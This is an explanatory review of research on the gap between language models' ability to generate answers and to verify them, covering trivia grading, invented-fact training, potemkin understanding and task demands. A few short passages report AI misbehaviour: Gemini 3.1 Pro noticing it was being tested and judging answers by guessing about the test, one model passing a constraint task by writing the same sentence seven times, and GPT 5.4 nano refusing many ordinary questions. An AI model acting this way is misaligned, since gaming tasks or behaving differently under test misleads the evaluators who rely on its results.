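Oh and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answer 905 trivia questions, then grade one another's answers and those of Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. The graders had no answer key. Each wrote its own marking guide first, and the researchers checked the marks by hand. GPT-3.5 answered 79% of the questions correctly but on average graded 62% of answers correctly. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and on average graded 80% correctly. PaLM-2 seemed to be an exception, with 66% for answering and an average of 70% for grading.

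These numbers make the graders look better than they are, because most of the answers were right. The last row below shows the score a grader would get by always giving the more common verdict. Davidson and colleagues subtract that score in their measure of verification.

| Grader | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4's answers | PaLM-2's answers | Vicuna's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | | 78% | 77% | 33% |
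| GPT-4 | 88% | | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 79% | 79% | | 52% |
| Always the commoner verdict | 79% | 88% | 66% | 54% |

Only GPT-4 did better than that row every time. PaLM-2 never did, so it is not really an exception. GPT-3.5 did worse on two of its three sets. The comparison is approximate because Oh and colleagues left out answers that a grader marked "I don't know" or still called partially correct.

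The most convincing results come from questions that the grading model had answered correctly. On those, GPT-3.5 accepted 221 of 323 wrong answers (68%) and PaLM-2 accepted 262 of 313 (84%). GPT-4 accepted only 118 of 578 (20%), but it also rejected 356 of the 1,658 right answers (21%). These models could produce the right answer but often failed to use it when grading other answers. They also failed to approve some of their own correct answers, about 4% for PaLM-2, 8% for GPT-4 and 18% for GPT-3.5.

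Some of the errors reflect unclear grading rules more than poor understanding. Vicuna often answered a question and then invented new ones, and the graders inconsistently marked such replies "incorrect", "partially correct" or "I don't know". A person would also need to be told how to grade an answer followed by nonsense. Oh and colleagues did not measure how well people would grade without an answer key, but it seems very unlikely that a person would accept 84% of wrong answers to questions she had just answered correctly.

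### Do models agree with themselves?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* to introduce a measure of how often a model's checks are consistent with the answers it generates. A model could look consistent by approving everything, so for some tasks they asked it to write both a right and a wrong answer, then had it check each one. For others, they had it choose between its own answer and an alternative, presented in random order.

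Chance agreement was about 50%. GPT-3.5's outputs agreed with each other 79% of the time, GPT-4's 76% and those of Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. GPT-4's figure was 95% for trivia questions but only 52% when it had to write in line with an assigned character's beliefs despite a conflicting instruction.

When a model's written answer and its check disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, so Li and colleagues also measured how accurate Alpaca was at writing and at checking. It was more accurate at checking on four of the six tasks. On one arithmetic puzzle, it judged proposed solutions correctly 97% of the time but solved only 44% itself. However, each check had only two possible answers, so Alpaca could get many right by guessing. After correcting for guesses, writing is ahead on four tasks and checking on two, including the puzzle. On the arithmetic task, for example, checking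 accuracy falls from 74% to 49%, below the 67% for writing.

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca further, using only the cases where its writing and its checking agreed, without telling it which answers were right. Agreement rose above 90%, and Alpaca became more accurate at both writing and checking. Since the training supplied no new answers, part of the original mismatch probably came from knowledge that Alpaca could use for one task but not the other. If the architecture could not understand what it wrote, the mismatch would be harder to repair this way.

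Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*) tested whether models can pick out their own best answers. They had each model answer a question several times, then choose the answer it thought best. They used the accuracy of a randomly picked answer to measure generation and the accuracy of the chosen answer to measure discrimination. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick. On school mathematics problems, for instance, Llama-3 70B scored 77.7% with random picks and 78.8% with its own choices. Llama-2 7B, a much smaller model, fell from 37% to 20% on trivia when it chose its own answers.

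This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that models will improve by judging their own work, but it only weakly supports the paradox, because most differences between the two abilities were close to zero. The test also limits how much choosing well can raise a model's score, since the choice makes no difference when all of the model's answers to a question are right or all are wrong. Such questions were probably common, because Jiang and colleagues sampled answers to which the model assigned high probability.

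The effect disappeared in the FLAN models, which did not learn purely by predicting the next word. That fits West and colleagues' suggestion that the training objective matters, but FLAN models differ from the rest in other ways too, and those could also explain the result.

### Potemkin understanding

GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. It then wrote lines that did not rhyme that way and, when asked, recognised that they did not. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that no person would give this combination of answers. They named potemkin understanding after Potemkin villages, façades built to give an illusion of substance.

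Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that labels every relevant definition or example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get haikus wrong in the same way each time. Exams can therefore use a small set of questions, a *keystone*, that only people with the correct interpretation answer correctly. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, and conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of a model only if it misunderstands in the same ways that people do.

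One experiment tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and treated a correct definition as evidence of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still got about 28% of questions wrong when classifying examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed 40% of the time both when writing examples to given requirements and when editing them.

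The paper doubles the classification error rate so that 1 means chance, which gives a figure of 0.55. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this inflates the numbers and halves all three rates. According to the paper, only the classification rate was doubled, so the post's figures of 20% for writing and editing are probably too low. The doubling is reasonable, since it has the same effect as correcting for guesses. After this correction, the models knew 45% of the classifications and wrote valid examples 60% of the time, as the paradox would predict. Before it, their classification accuracy was 72%, higher than their accuracy at writing examples.

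The post's stronger objection to the idea of a keystone is that students often memorise a definition and can't apply it, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. Educational psychologists call what these students have *inert knowledge*. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) traces the term to Alfred North Whitehead in 1929, and gives the example of a language learner who knows how to form the present progressive but can't do so spontaneously in conversation. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites research on people with certain clinical conditions who can say what somebody else believes but fail to use this to predict what that person will do.

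Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people. They added correct classifications to the keystone and found that a model that passed this harder version was only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. They also give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The post's author wishes they had measured a human baseline but doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. That seems right for haikus and rhymes, but it is less clear for the psychology questions, where models read posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" and said whether the writer showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, and a model that disagreed with them may not have misunderstood the concept.

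A further experiment, closer to West and colleagues' work, asked models about their own text. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%, but Gemini 2.0 did so in under 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, did so in 2% or less. On this test, at least, some models from early 2025 had hardly any gap between what they wrote and how they classified it.

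The reasoning models did no better on another automated test. Models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then rejected the answer. The grades were wrong 31% of the time overall and 33% of the time for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. But they also asked models to write slightly wrong answers, and a model that accidentally wrote a right one, then correctly approved it, would count as failing, which raises the figure.

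### Newer models

The models in West and colleagues' study are now several generations old. The 2026 evidence comes from different tasks, and only some of it resembles the paradox. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models had to choose strategies in a market where sellers compete over location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one set of instructions, it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, about 26% of the time, but the paper's figures imply that it did not act on about half of the correct strategies it described. Describing a strategy without acting on it is like defining a concept without being able to use it, though both models are small versions of their families.

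In constrained writing, models still understand better than they generate, as they did in West and colleagues' study. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint. One task was to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. In its reasoning, Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words and caught errors, yet its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words. Another model passed by writing the same sentence seven times. The paper treats partial success as evidence that a model understood a constraint. That is generous, but Claude's reasoning does show that it knew what the task required.

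*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) also found that models were better at recognising acceptable answers than at listing them. The gap was smaller in the strongest commercial models, but it remained. For images, *GENIUS* (2026) turned drawing tasks into multiple-choice questions about how the finished picture should look. The models' failures came mainly from drawing the picture, and less from misunderstanding what it should show. Hints written by people helped, but did not fully make up for a weaker model.

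## What evidence says that models recognise answers before they can produce them?

Language models usually learn to recognise a new fact as true before they can state it. The best evidence comes from an experiment that taught models invented facts and tested them throughout training, so it shows the order of learning directly. In tests on finished models, smaller models often judge answers better than they write them, but some of the strongest models tested do the reverse. Part of the published gap between recognising and producing answers comes from guessing, or from how researchers measure it.

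### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers rarely know how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data, so they can't easily tell how much exposure the model needed before it could recognise or state the fact. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, and the researchers trained eight open models on all 1,500, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families.

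After each pass through the training sentences, the researchers tested generation with questions such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" They tested verification by asking whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and by offering false pairings that the model should reject. The training sentences contained no questions, so the models could not learn the format of the tests from them. Each verification question had two versions, one asking whether the answer was correct and one asking whether it was incorrect, so a general tendency to say "True" would not raise a model's score.

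All eight models could verify the facts before they could generate them, and this held in each of the six areas. At some points in training, a model verified facts with accuracy well above chance but almost never produced the right answer. Generation usually caught up with more training, and faster in the larger models, though the smaller Phi model still had a gap at the end. The standard measure of training progress, how well the model predicts the training sentences, often improved smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

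Davidson and colleagues suggest that generating an answer is harder than judging one because it involves more choices. A model judging an answer chooses between "True" and "False", but a model producing a name has to do so one token at a time, and any wrong token makes the name wrong. As an invented example, if "Hoibalbali" takes five tokens and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it produces the whole name only about 33% of the time.

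The verification test may have been fairly easy, however. The false pairings that the paper describes join an invented answer to something real, such as Hoibalbali and malaria. The researchers chose real diseases because Hoibalbali clearly does not cure malaria, whereas nobody can be sure that one invented drug fails to cure another invented disease. But a model could reject the malaria pairing because of what it had already learned about malaria, and accept the true pairing because the two strange names have appeared together before. That would still be a kind of recognition, but weaker than having learned which drug cures which disease.

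### Forgetting and updating

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their verification declined more slowly and levelled off well above their generation. It levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. This resembles the example of Carla, the invented Dutch speaker who still understood words she could no longer produce. So a finished model that can verify a fact but not state it may never have learned to state it, or may have forgotten how.

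In the third phase, the researchers took models that had learned a fact, rewrote all ten sentences with a new answer and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one. But when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both the old and the new. Davidson and colleagues call this a *multi-verse* state.

None of the new sentences included a statement that the old answer was wrong, so the models had no basis for rejecting it. Real updates often lack such a statement too. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may never mention the previous one. The result also fits the idea that these models verify an answer partly by whether it has appeared together with the subject, which would be true of both the old and new answers.

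After these facts change, the model states the current answer correctly but fails to reject the obsolete one, so it arguably generates better than it verifies. The same model can verify better than it generates while it is still learning a fact.

The researchers looked for something similar in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a particular song held a particular position in a given week. The odds of correctly rejecting a song were roughly 40% lower if it had held the position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten, and the effect was strongest for the weeks immediately before and after. This may be a lingering multi-verse state, but it could also mean that the models remembered a song's position correctly and the date only vaguely.

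### Facts that commercial models met in training

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control the training data of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, so they compared facts that probably differ in how often people write about them. They asked about closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of National Basketball Association (NBA) games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. For old or obscure facts, the models could neither generate nor verify the answer. With somewhat more coverage, they could verify the answer but often couldn't generate it, and with a lot of coverage they could do both. S&P 500 prices reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

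For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked whether a given score was right, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, which were up to ten points off. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If GPT 5.4 checks both scores, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's 2.4% of the time, both about 10% of the time and neither 17.6% of the time. These four figures assume that its mistakes about true and false scores are unrelated.

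Verification is still ahead of generation here after a correction for guessing. GPT 5.4 averages 84% across true and false candidates, which is what a model would score if it knew 68% of the games and guessed on the rest. That 68% is higher than the 50% for generation. The formula that Davidson and colleagues use gives 0.34, but it can't give more than 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of true and false candidates, so 0.34 can't be compared directly with the 50%.

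The researchers also tested smaller versions of both models, which they say were made by *distillation*, a method that trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They report that distillation widens the gap. The table shows averages over the three sets of facts. The last column, which is not in the paper, corrects verification for guessing as above.

| Model | Generation | Verification | Verification after correcting for guesses |
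|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | below zero |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

The uncorrected gap grows from 28 to 39 points in the GPT family and from 18 to 31 points in the Gemini family. Guessing would produce much of that growth, because a model that forgets everything scores 0% on generation but still scores 50% on verification. After the correction, the average gap is close to zero in every model except GPT 5.4 nano, which did worse than a coin toss. So distillation made the models worse at both tasks, but these averages are not good evidence that it widened the gap. The averages can also hide a real gap for some facts, as they do for the basketball games, because they include lottery numbers that the models mostly don't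 know and share prices that they mostly do.

Refusals may explain some of the remaining gap. GPT 5.4 nano refused many questions that asked it to generate an answer, but none of the models refused to verify one. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and in two cases it judged lottery numbers without remembering the draw. In one, it accepted the numbers because it reasoned that statements in such prompts are usually accurate. In the other, it reasoned that the numbers were probably made up as a test.

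Giving the models more room to reason hardly changed how often they generated the right answer, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept any statement, true or false. For example, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but rejected 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

The main limitation of the experiment with invented facts is that Davidson and colleagues taught them to models that had already been trained. They did not test the order of learning during *pretraining*, when a model first learns from a huge body of text. In that text a fact may appear a few times, buried in long documents, whereas the invented facts came in short sentences that stated them outright. The researchers expect larger gaps under ordinary conditions, and the commercial models' results are broadly compatible with the same order of learning, but neither tests this directly. The facts also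 needed only one step of recall, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can check a chain of reasoning before they can produce one.

### Judging and answering the same questions

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models as both "speakers" and "listeners" on the same items. As speakers, the models had to produce an appropriate response, and as listeners they had to judge whether a response was appropriate, which takes more than comprehension.

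The fairest of Sieker and Zarrieß's three comparisons used short German stories to test the choice between words like "the" and "a". People say "the sun" and not "a sun" because everyone knows there is only one. In each story, only one of two such words was appropriate. As speakers, models chose one of the two words to fill a gap in a sentence. As listeners, they judged whether the finished sentence was appropriate. Guessing would be right half the time in both roles, so it can't explain a difference between them.

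| Model | Judged the sentence correctly | Chose the right word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

Eight of the ten open models were better at judging sentences than at choosing the right word, and so were GPT-4o and, slightly, GPT-4.1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but misjudged some sentences. They may have been lenient judges. A sentence with "a" where "the" belongs is odd but understandable, and a judge has to decide whether it is odd enough to reject, whereas a speaker who sees both words only has to pick the better one. Five-year-olds did much the same with "some" and "all". Sieker and Zarrieß did not test this explanation.

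Most of the other models tended to choose "a" by default. They were nearly always right when "a" was appropriate, but often did no better than chance when "the" was. Yet they were almost perfect at judging the same sentences. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that models may have copied "a" from earlier in the story. This kind of gap is better evidence of a writing habit than of the order in which the models learned the rule.

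Most models were less likely to choose the right word in sentences they judged correctly than in sentences they misjudged. GPT-4o chose the right word in 64% of the sentences it judged correctly and in all of those it misjudged. If judging and speaking drew on the same knowledge, the opposite should happen. The same habit of favouring "a" probably explains the result, since it would produce this pattern if most of a model's mistakes as a judge were about sentences where "a" was right.

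The other two comparisons are less fair to speakers. In one, models responded to political questions and claims that rested on a false assumption, as "How old is the current king of France?" does. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B challenged the assumption only 2% of the time as a speaker, but judged 33% of responses correctly as a listener. The speaker had to notice the false assumption, while the listener was told what it was. The listener also had only three labels to choose from, so random guessing would score about 33% too. The test covered only three models.

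The third comparison used logic puzzles. Models either completed a conclusion with a colour or judged whether a complete conclusion was true or false. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% at judging conclusions and 3% at completing them, but guessing would score about 50% on true-or-false questions. GPT-5 got everything right on both tasks, and GPT-4.1 did much better at completing conclusions (69%) than at judging them (41%).

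Some of the low scores come from models not following the instructions. Sieker and Zarrieß told the models to answer with a single word or label, and used a program to read the answers. The program could read only about 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on the logic puzzles, and Claude's score as a judge was also about 5%. It could read none of Qwen-3-8B's answers in either role. Claude's low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles logic. Its result on "the" and "a" is more reliable, because the program could read all its answers there.

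### Right answers that models seldom give

A model may know an answer is right but rarely give it, because people rarely say it. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. A good judge should accept both helium and oganesson, but almost everybody will say helium. If researchers measure generation by how probable each answer is, a model will seem not to know that oganesson is a noble gas.

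They propose a correction that compares how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a right one and when asked for a wrong one:

odds that the answer is right ≈ P(answer | asked for a right one) ÷ P(answer | asked for a wrong one)

An idealised speaker shows why this works. Suppose it is 95% sure that helium is a noble gas and 95% sure that oganesson is. It names helium 30% of the time when asked for a right answer if it believes helium is right, and 30% of the time when asked for a wrong answer if it believes helium is wrong. The probability that it names helium is then 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 when asked for a right answer and 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 when asked for a wrong one, a ratio of 19. For oganesson, with 0.1% in place of 30%, the probabilities are 0.00095 and 0.00005, and the ratio is again 19. These are the odds for something 95% certain, and they don't depend on how popular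 the answer is.

The calculation assumes that an answer is as popular among right answers as among wrong ones, which Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge they can't check in a real model. To rank the answers to one question, it is enough for the ratio between the two popularities to be about the same for every answer.

Before any training, they tried this correction and a simpler one that subtracts how likely the text is without a question. The table shows how often a right answer outscored a wrong one for the same question, where 50% is chance. For generation, it shows results from whichever correction worked better.

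| Task | Generation, uncorrected | Generation, corrected | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (Gemma-2-9b) | 58% | 81% | 78% |
| Writing Python code (Gemma-4-31b) | 66% | 73% | 91% |
| Naming members of a category (Gemma-2-9b) | 67% | 81% | 95% |

The correction removed the whole gap between verification and generation for following instructions. In the other two tasks it removed a quarter to a half of the gap, and verification was still clearly ahead. So when a model seems able to verify an answer but not generate it, the model may sometimes know the answer but rarely have reason to say it.

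Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to rank answers in the same order as the models' own verdicts, with the correction applied and with some answers labelled right or wrong. The score for generated code rose from 73% to 94% in Gemma-4-31b, and the score for following instructions rose to 85% in Gemma-2-9b. Verification mostly stayed about the same or improved. This suggests that a model's ability to verify answers can be used to improve the answers it generates, though some of the gain may come from the labels. Training on the labels alone worked better than the new method for code in a Qwen model.

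This study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which verification was better. They also scored fixed lists of answers and did not show that the models' own first answers improved.

### One name for several measures

Researchers use "generation–verification gap" for quantities that can have opposite signs. Davidson and colleagues define it as accuracy at verifying minus accuracy at generating. In *Mind the Gap*, by Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a model answers each question many times, judges each answer and discards those it rates poorly. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them.

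A gap in this sense can be positive even when a model is much better at answering than at judging answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, then accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so its accuracy rises from 90% on all answers to 93% on the ones it accepts. The gap is positive because the model's verdicts are slightly better than random.

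Song and colleagues gave several families of open models two sets of mathematics problems and collected 128 answers to each problem. The smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers, even though they could solve some of the problems. Larger models benefited more when they wrote out their reasoning and then gave a score than when they only labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". When they reasoned before scoring, models trained with more computation removed a larger share of their errors. This is some evidence that larger models are better at verifying their own mathematics, but most models gained nothing from filtering on tasks that required them to retrieve information.

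Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use "generation-verification gap" for almost the opposite problem, in which verification lags behind generation. A model answers each question several times, and a verifier picks one answer. The gap is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the attempts, minus the share where the verifier picks a right one.

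This gap can never be negative, because a verifier can't pick a right answer that isn't there. The gap also strongly favours generation. A model that is right 20% of the time on every question, independently on each attempt, has about an 89% chance of producing at least one right answer in ten attempts. A verifier could be much more reliable than this model and still pick the right answer less than 89% of the time. So the gap shows how much a better verifier could help, but not which ability came first or which is stronger.

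Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that different verifiers make different mistakes. They combined the verdicts of many models, none larger than about 70 billion parameters, and gave more weight to the more reliable ones. They had correct labels for only 1% of the questions, so they estimated reliability mostly from how often the verifiers agreed. This assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are independent, which may not hold for models trained on similar text. Even so, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% when the combined verifier chose among its answers, about as high as OpenAI's o3-mini (86.7%). So if one verifier chooses answers poorly, that doesn't show that the information needed to choose well was missing.

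### Facts, computations and matters of taste

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap. A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as with the basketball scores. A *computational* gap is the difference between checking a solution and finding one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but the solution takes only a minute to check. Many computer scientists believe that some problems are fundamentally like this, though the general claim, that P is not equal to NP, is unproven. An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between appreciating good work and making it, as with most people who admire Shakespeare but could not write like him.

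Facts, skills and taste differ in how well researchers can measure them. Researchers can trace a fact to particular training sentences and check whether an answer is right. They can also check a solution to a puzzle, but they can't easily trace the skill that produced it. Matters of taste have no agreed right answer. In earlier work, Davidson and others found that models often preferred a stronger model's writing to their own. This may reflect good taste, or a preference for longer or more polished text, which West and colleagues' crowd workers also showed.

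Davidson and colleagues think West and colleagues found the opposite pattern because they tested a different kind of task, but leave open why that changes the direction. One likely reason is the number of acceptable answers. A basketball game has one final score, which is hard to recall, but a false score ten points away is fairly easy to reject. A news article has countless acceptable summaries, so writing one is easy, but rejecting a polished summary with one wrong name requires close reading. If this is right, models should be better at checking answers than producing them when there are few right answers and the wrong ones are easy to spot, and worse in the opposite case. This also fits the finding that GPT-4 could often check but not write ten-word sentences with fixed words in fixed places.

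The kind of task doesn't fully explain when this gap appears, because studies disagree even about facts. GPT-3.5 was better at answering trivia questions than at grading answers to them, and Song and colleagues found no gap in Qwen-2 models on a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues reply that models had probably seen those facts often enough for generation to catch up with recognition. That is plausible for popular trivia, but to be convincing it needs a separate measure of how often the models had met each fact. Without one, almost any missing gap could be explained by too much or too little exposure. Davidson and colleagues took a step towards such a measure by ranking share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers by likely coverage before looking at the models' answers.

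## Are the tests given to children and to models comparable?

Only some of the tests are comparable. Researchers usually test toddlers' comprehension with wrong options that are easy to reject, and test their production by asking for one particular word. The best-known study of the reverse order in models used some wrong options that were very hard to reject, and writing tasks with many acceptable answers. Either design can create or hide a gap between comprehension and production. Small models also score differently depending on whether researchers ask them a question or measure the probabilities they assign.

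### How the foil changes the result

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right answer to a question, 0.40 to one wrong answer and 0.02 to each of fifteen other wrong answers. Its most probable answer is wrong, so researchers who take that as its answer will record a failure to generate the right answer.

They then offer the model two options, the right answer and a foil, and the model picks between them in proportion to these probabilities:

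P(picks the right answer) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + probability of the foil)

The model is right 94% of the time against one of the weak foils (0.30 ÷ 0.32) but only 43% of the time against the strong one (0.30 ÷ 0.70), which is below chance. Its knowledge is the same in both tests. With the weak foil it looks like a toddler who recognises a word but can't say it, while with the strong foil it seems not to recognise the answer either. Correcting for guessing does not remove this difference, because it turns 94% into about 88% and 43% into a negative number.

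Researchers who picked a foil at random from the sixteen wrong answers would usually get a weak one, and the model would be right about 91% of the time. Researchers trying to make the model fail would look for the strong one. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, suggest that this kind of selection is why West and colleagues found models worse at choosing answers than at writing them. It could account for GPT-4's 19% on news summaries, where the foils were deliberately hard. It is a weaker explanation for the results on the eleven datasets that came with their own wrong options.

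### A model that writes well and judges badly

The opposite result is just as easy to produce. Suppose another invented model's top answer is always right, but as a judge it says yes to 95% of right candidates and 85% of wrong ones. Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of right candidates it accepts and the share of wrong candidates it rejects:

(95% + 15%) ÷ 2 = 55%

Random guessing would score 50%, so this model seems to write perfectly but have almost no ability to judge. If nine out of ten candidates were right, though, it would judge 87% of them correctly.

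As a judge, the model accepts too many answers and is bad at telling right ones from wrong ones. Psychologists separate these two faults with *signal detection theory*, which assumes that each candidate gives the judge an impression of how right it is, and that the judge says yes when the impression is strong enough. If the impressions of right and wrong candidates follow two bell curves of equal width, accepting 95% of right candidates and 85% of wrong ones puts the centres of the curves 0.61 standard deviations apart. With the best possible threshold for saying yes, the same judge would score 62%. Shown a right and a wrong candidate side by side, it would pick the right one 67% of the time. So a change of format can add 12 points to the score without any change in what the model knows. But 67% is still poor for a model whose own answers are always right, so its habit of saying yes explains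 only part of its failure.

Some real models are also biased towards "yes". *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that many models favoured "yes" or "maybe" on a set of medical questions, which raised their scores because a disproportionate number of the correct answers were "yes". Newer models favoured "yes" less and scored lower.

### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can test it without asking it anything. To find out whether it has learned that a verb must agree with its subject, they give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. They could also ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

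Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions, using three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), say whether a single sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best scores. When asked, models that could do the task at all did better when they saw both sentences than when they saw one, as signal detection theory would predict. In general, the less a question resembled predicting the next word, the less a model's answers matched its probabilities.

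Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned the grammar even if it answers a question about it wrongly. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between *competence*, what a person knows about a language, and *performance*, what the person does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply to models, because extra time can help people recover from a mistake but doesn't help a model. This objection is weaker now that many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can correct errors.

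These results can also be read as support for the Generative AI Paradox. A model writes from the same probabilities that Hu and Levy measured, while its answer to a question about a sentence is a judgment. These models therefore had better grammar in the probabilities they write from than in their judgments. However, comparing two probabilities is much easier than writing a sentence because there are only two options, and it doesn't show whether the model understands either sentence.

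### Task demands

A child may have the ability a test is meant to measure but still fail because she forgets the question or doesn't understand it. Developmental psychologists call these extra difficulties *task demands*. Putting a sum into a story adds task demands to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the test harder without adding any.

Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models most, as they hurt younger children most. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, each with a more and a less demanding method. For two abilities, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose one. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost 13 dollars and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. The coat costs 1.50 dollars, but 3 dollars comes to mind first. In the less demanding version, the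 model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. For the other two abilities, predicting words and judging grammar, they compared asking the model with reading its probabilities.

Larger models usually had a smaller gap between the two methods, and the trend was statistically significant for every ability except the one tested by puzzles like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training. The less demanding method revealed both abilities earlier in training. Similarly, the infants looked at a named picture before they could talk. Hu and Frank cite that experiment but do not claim that a small model is like a young child.

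Guessing could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a small model knows 10% of the answers and a large one knows 90%, and neither has any trouble with the task. If they write their answers, they score 10% and 90%. If they choose between two options and guess when they don't know, they score 55% and 95%. Hu and Frank measured the gap in odds, and in this example having two options multiplies the odds of a right answer by 11 for the small model but only by about 2 for the large one. The gap shrinks with size even though task demands play no part. Critics of the tests on children's grammar raised a similar objection in 1972. The objection doesn't apply to the word-prediction test, where the model had no options to guess from and the gap still shrank, so that test is the best evidence that task demands matter.

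### The dispute over grammar and saying yes

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences, half of them incorrect, was grammatically correct. Each model got every sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time on average, and 75% of all their answers were "yes". One of the GPT-3 models, davinci3, answered yes 89% of the time, so it was nearly perfect on the correct sentences and wrong about most of the incorrect ones. The models also often changed their answers when asked the same question again. The 80 people who took the test were much better at rejecting incorrect sentences, and their answers became steadier with repetition.

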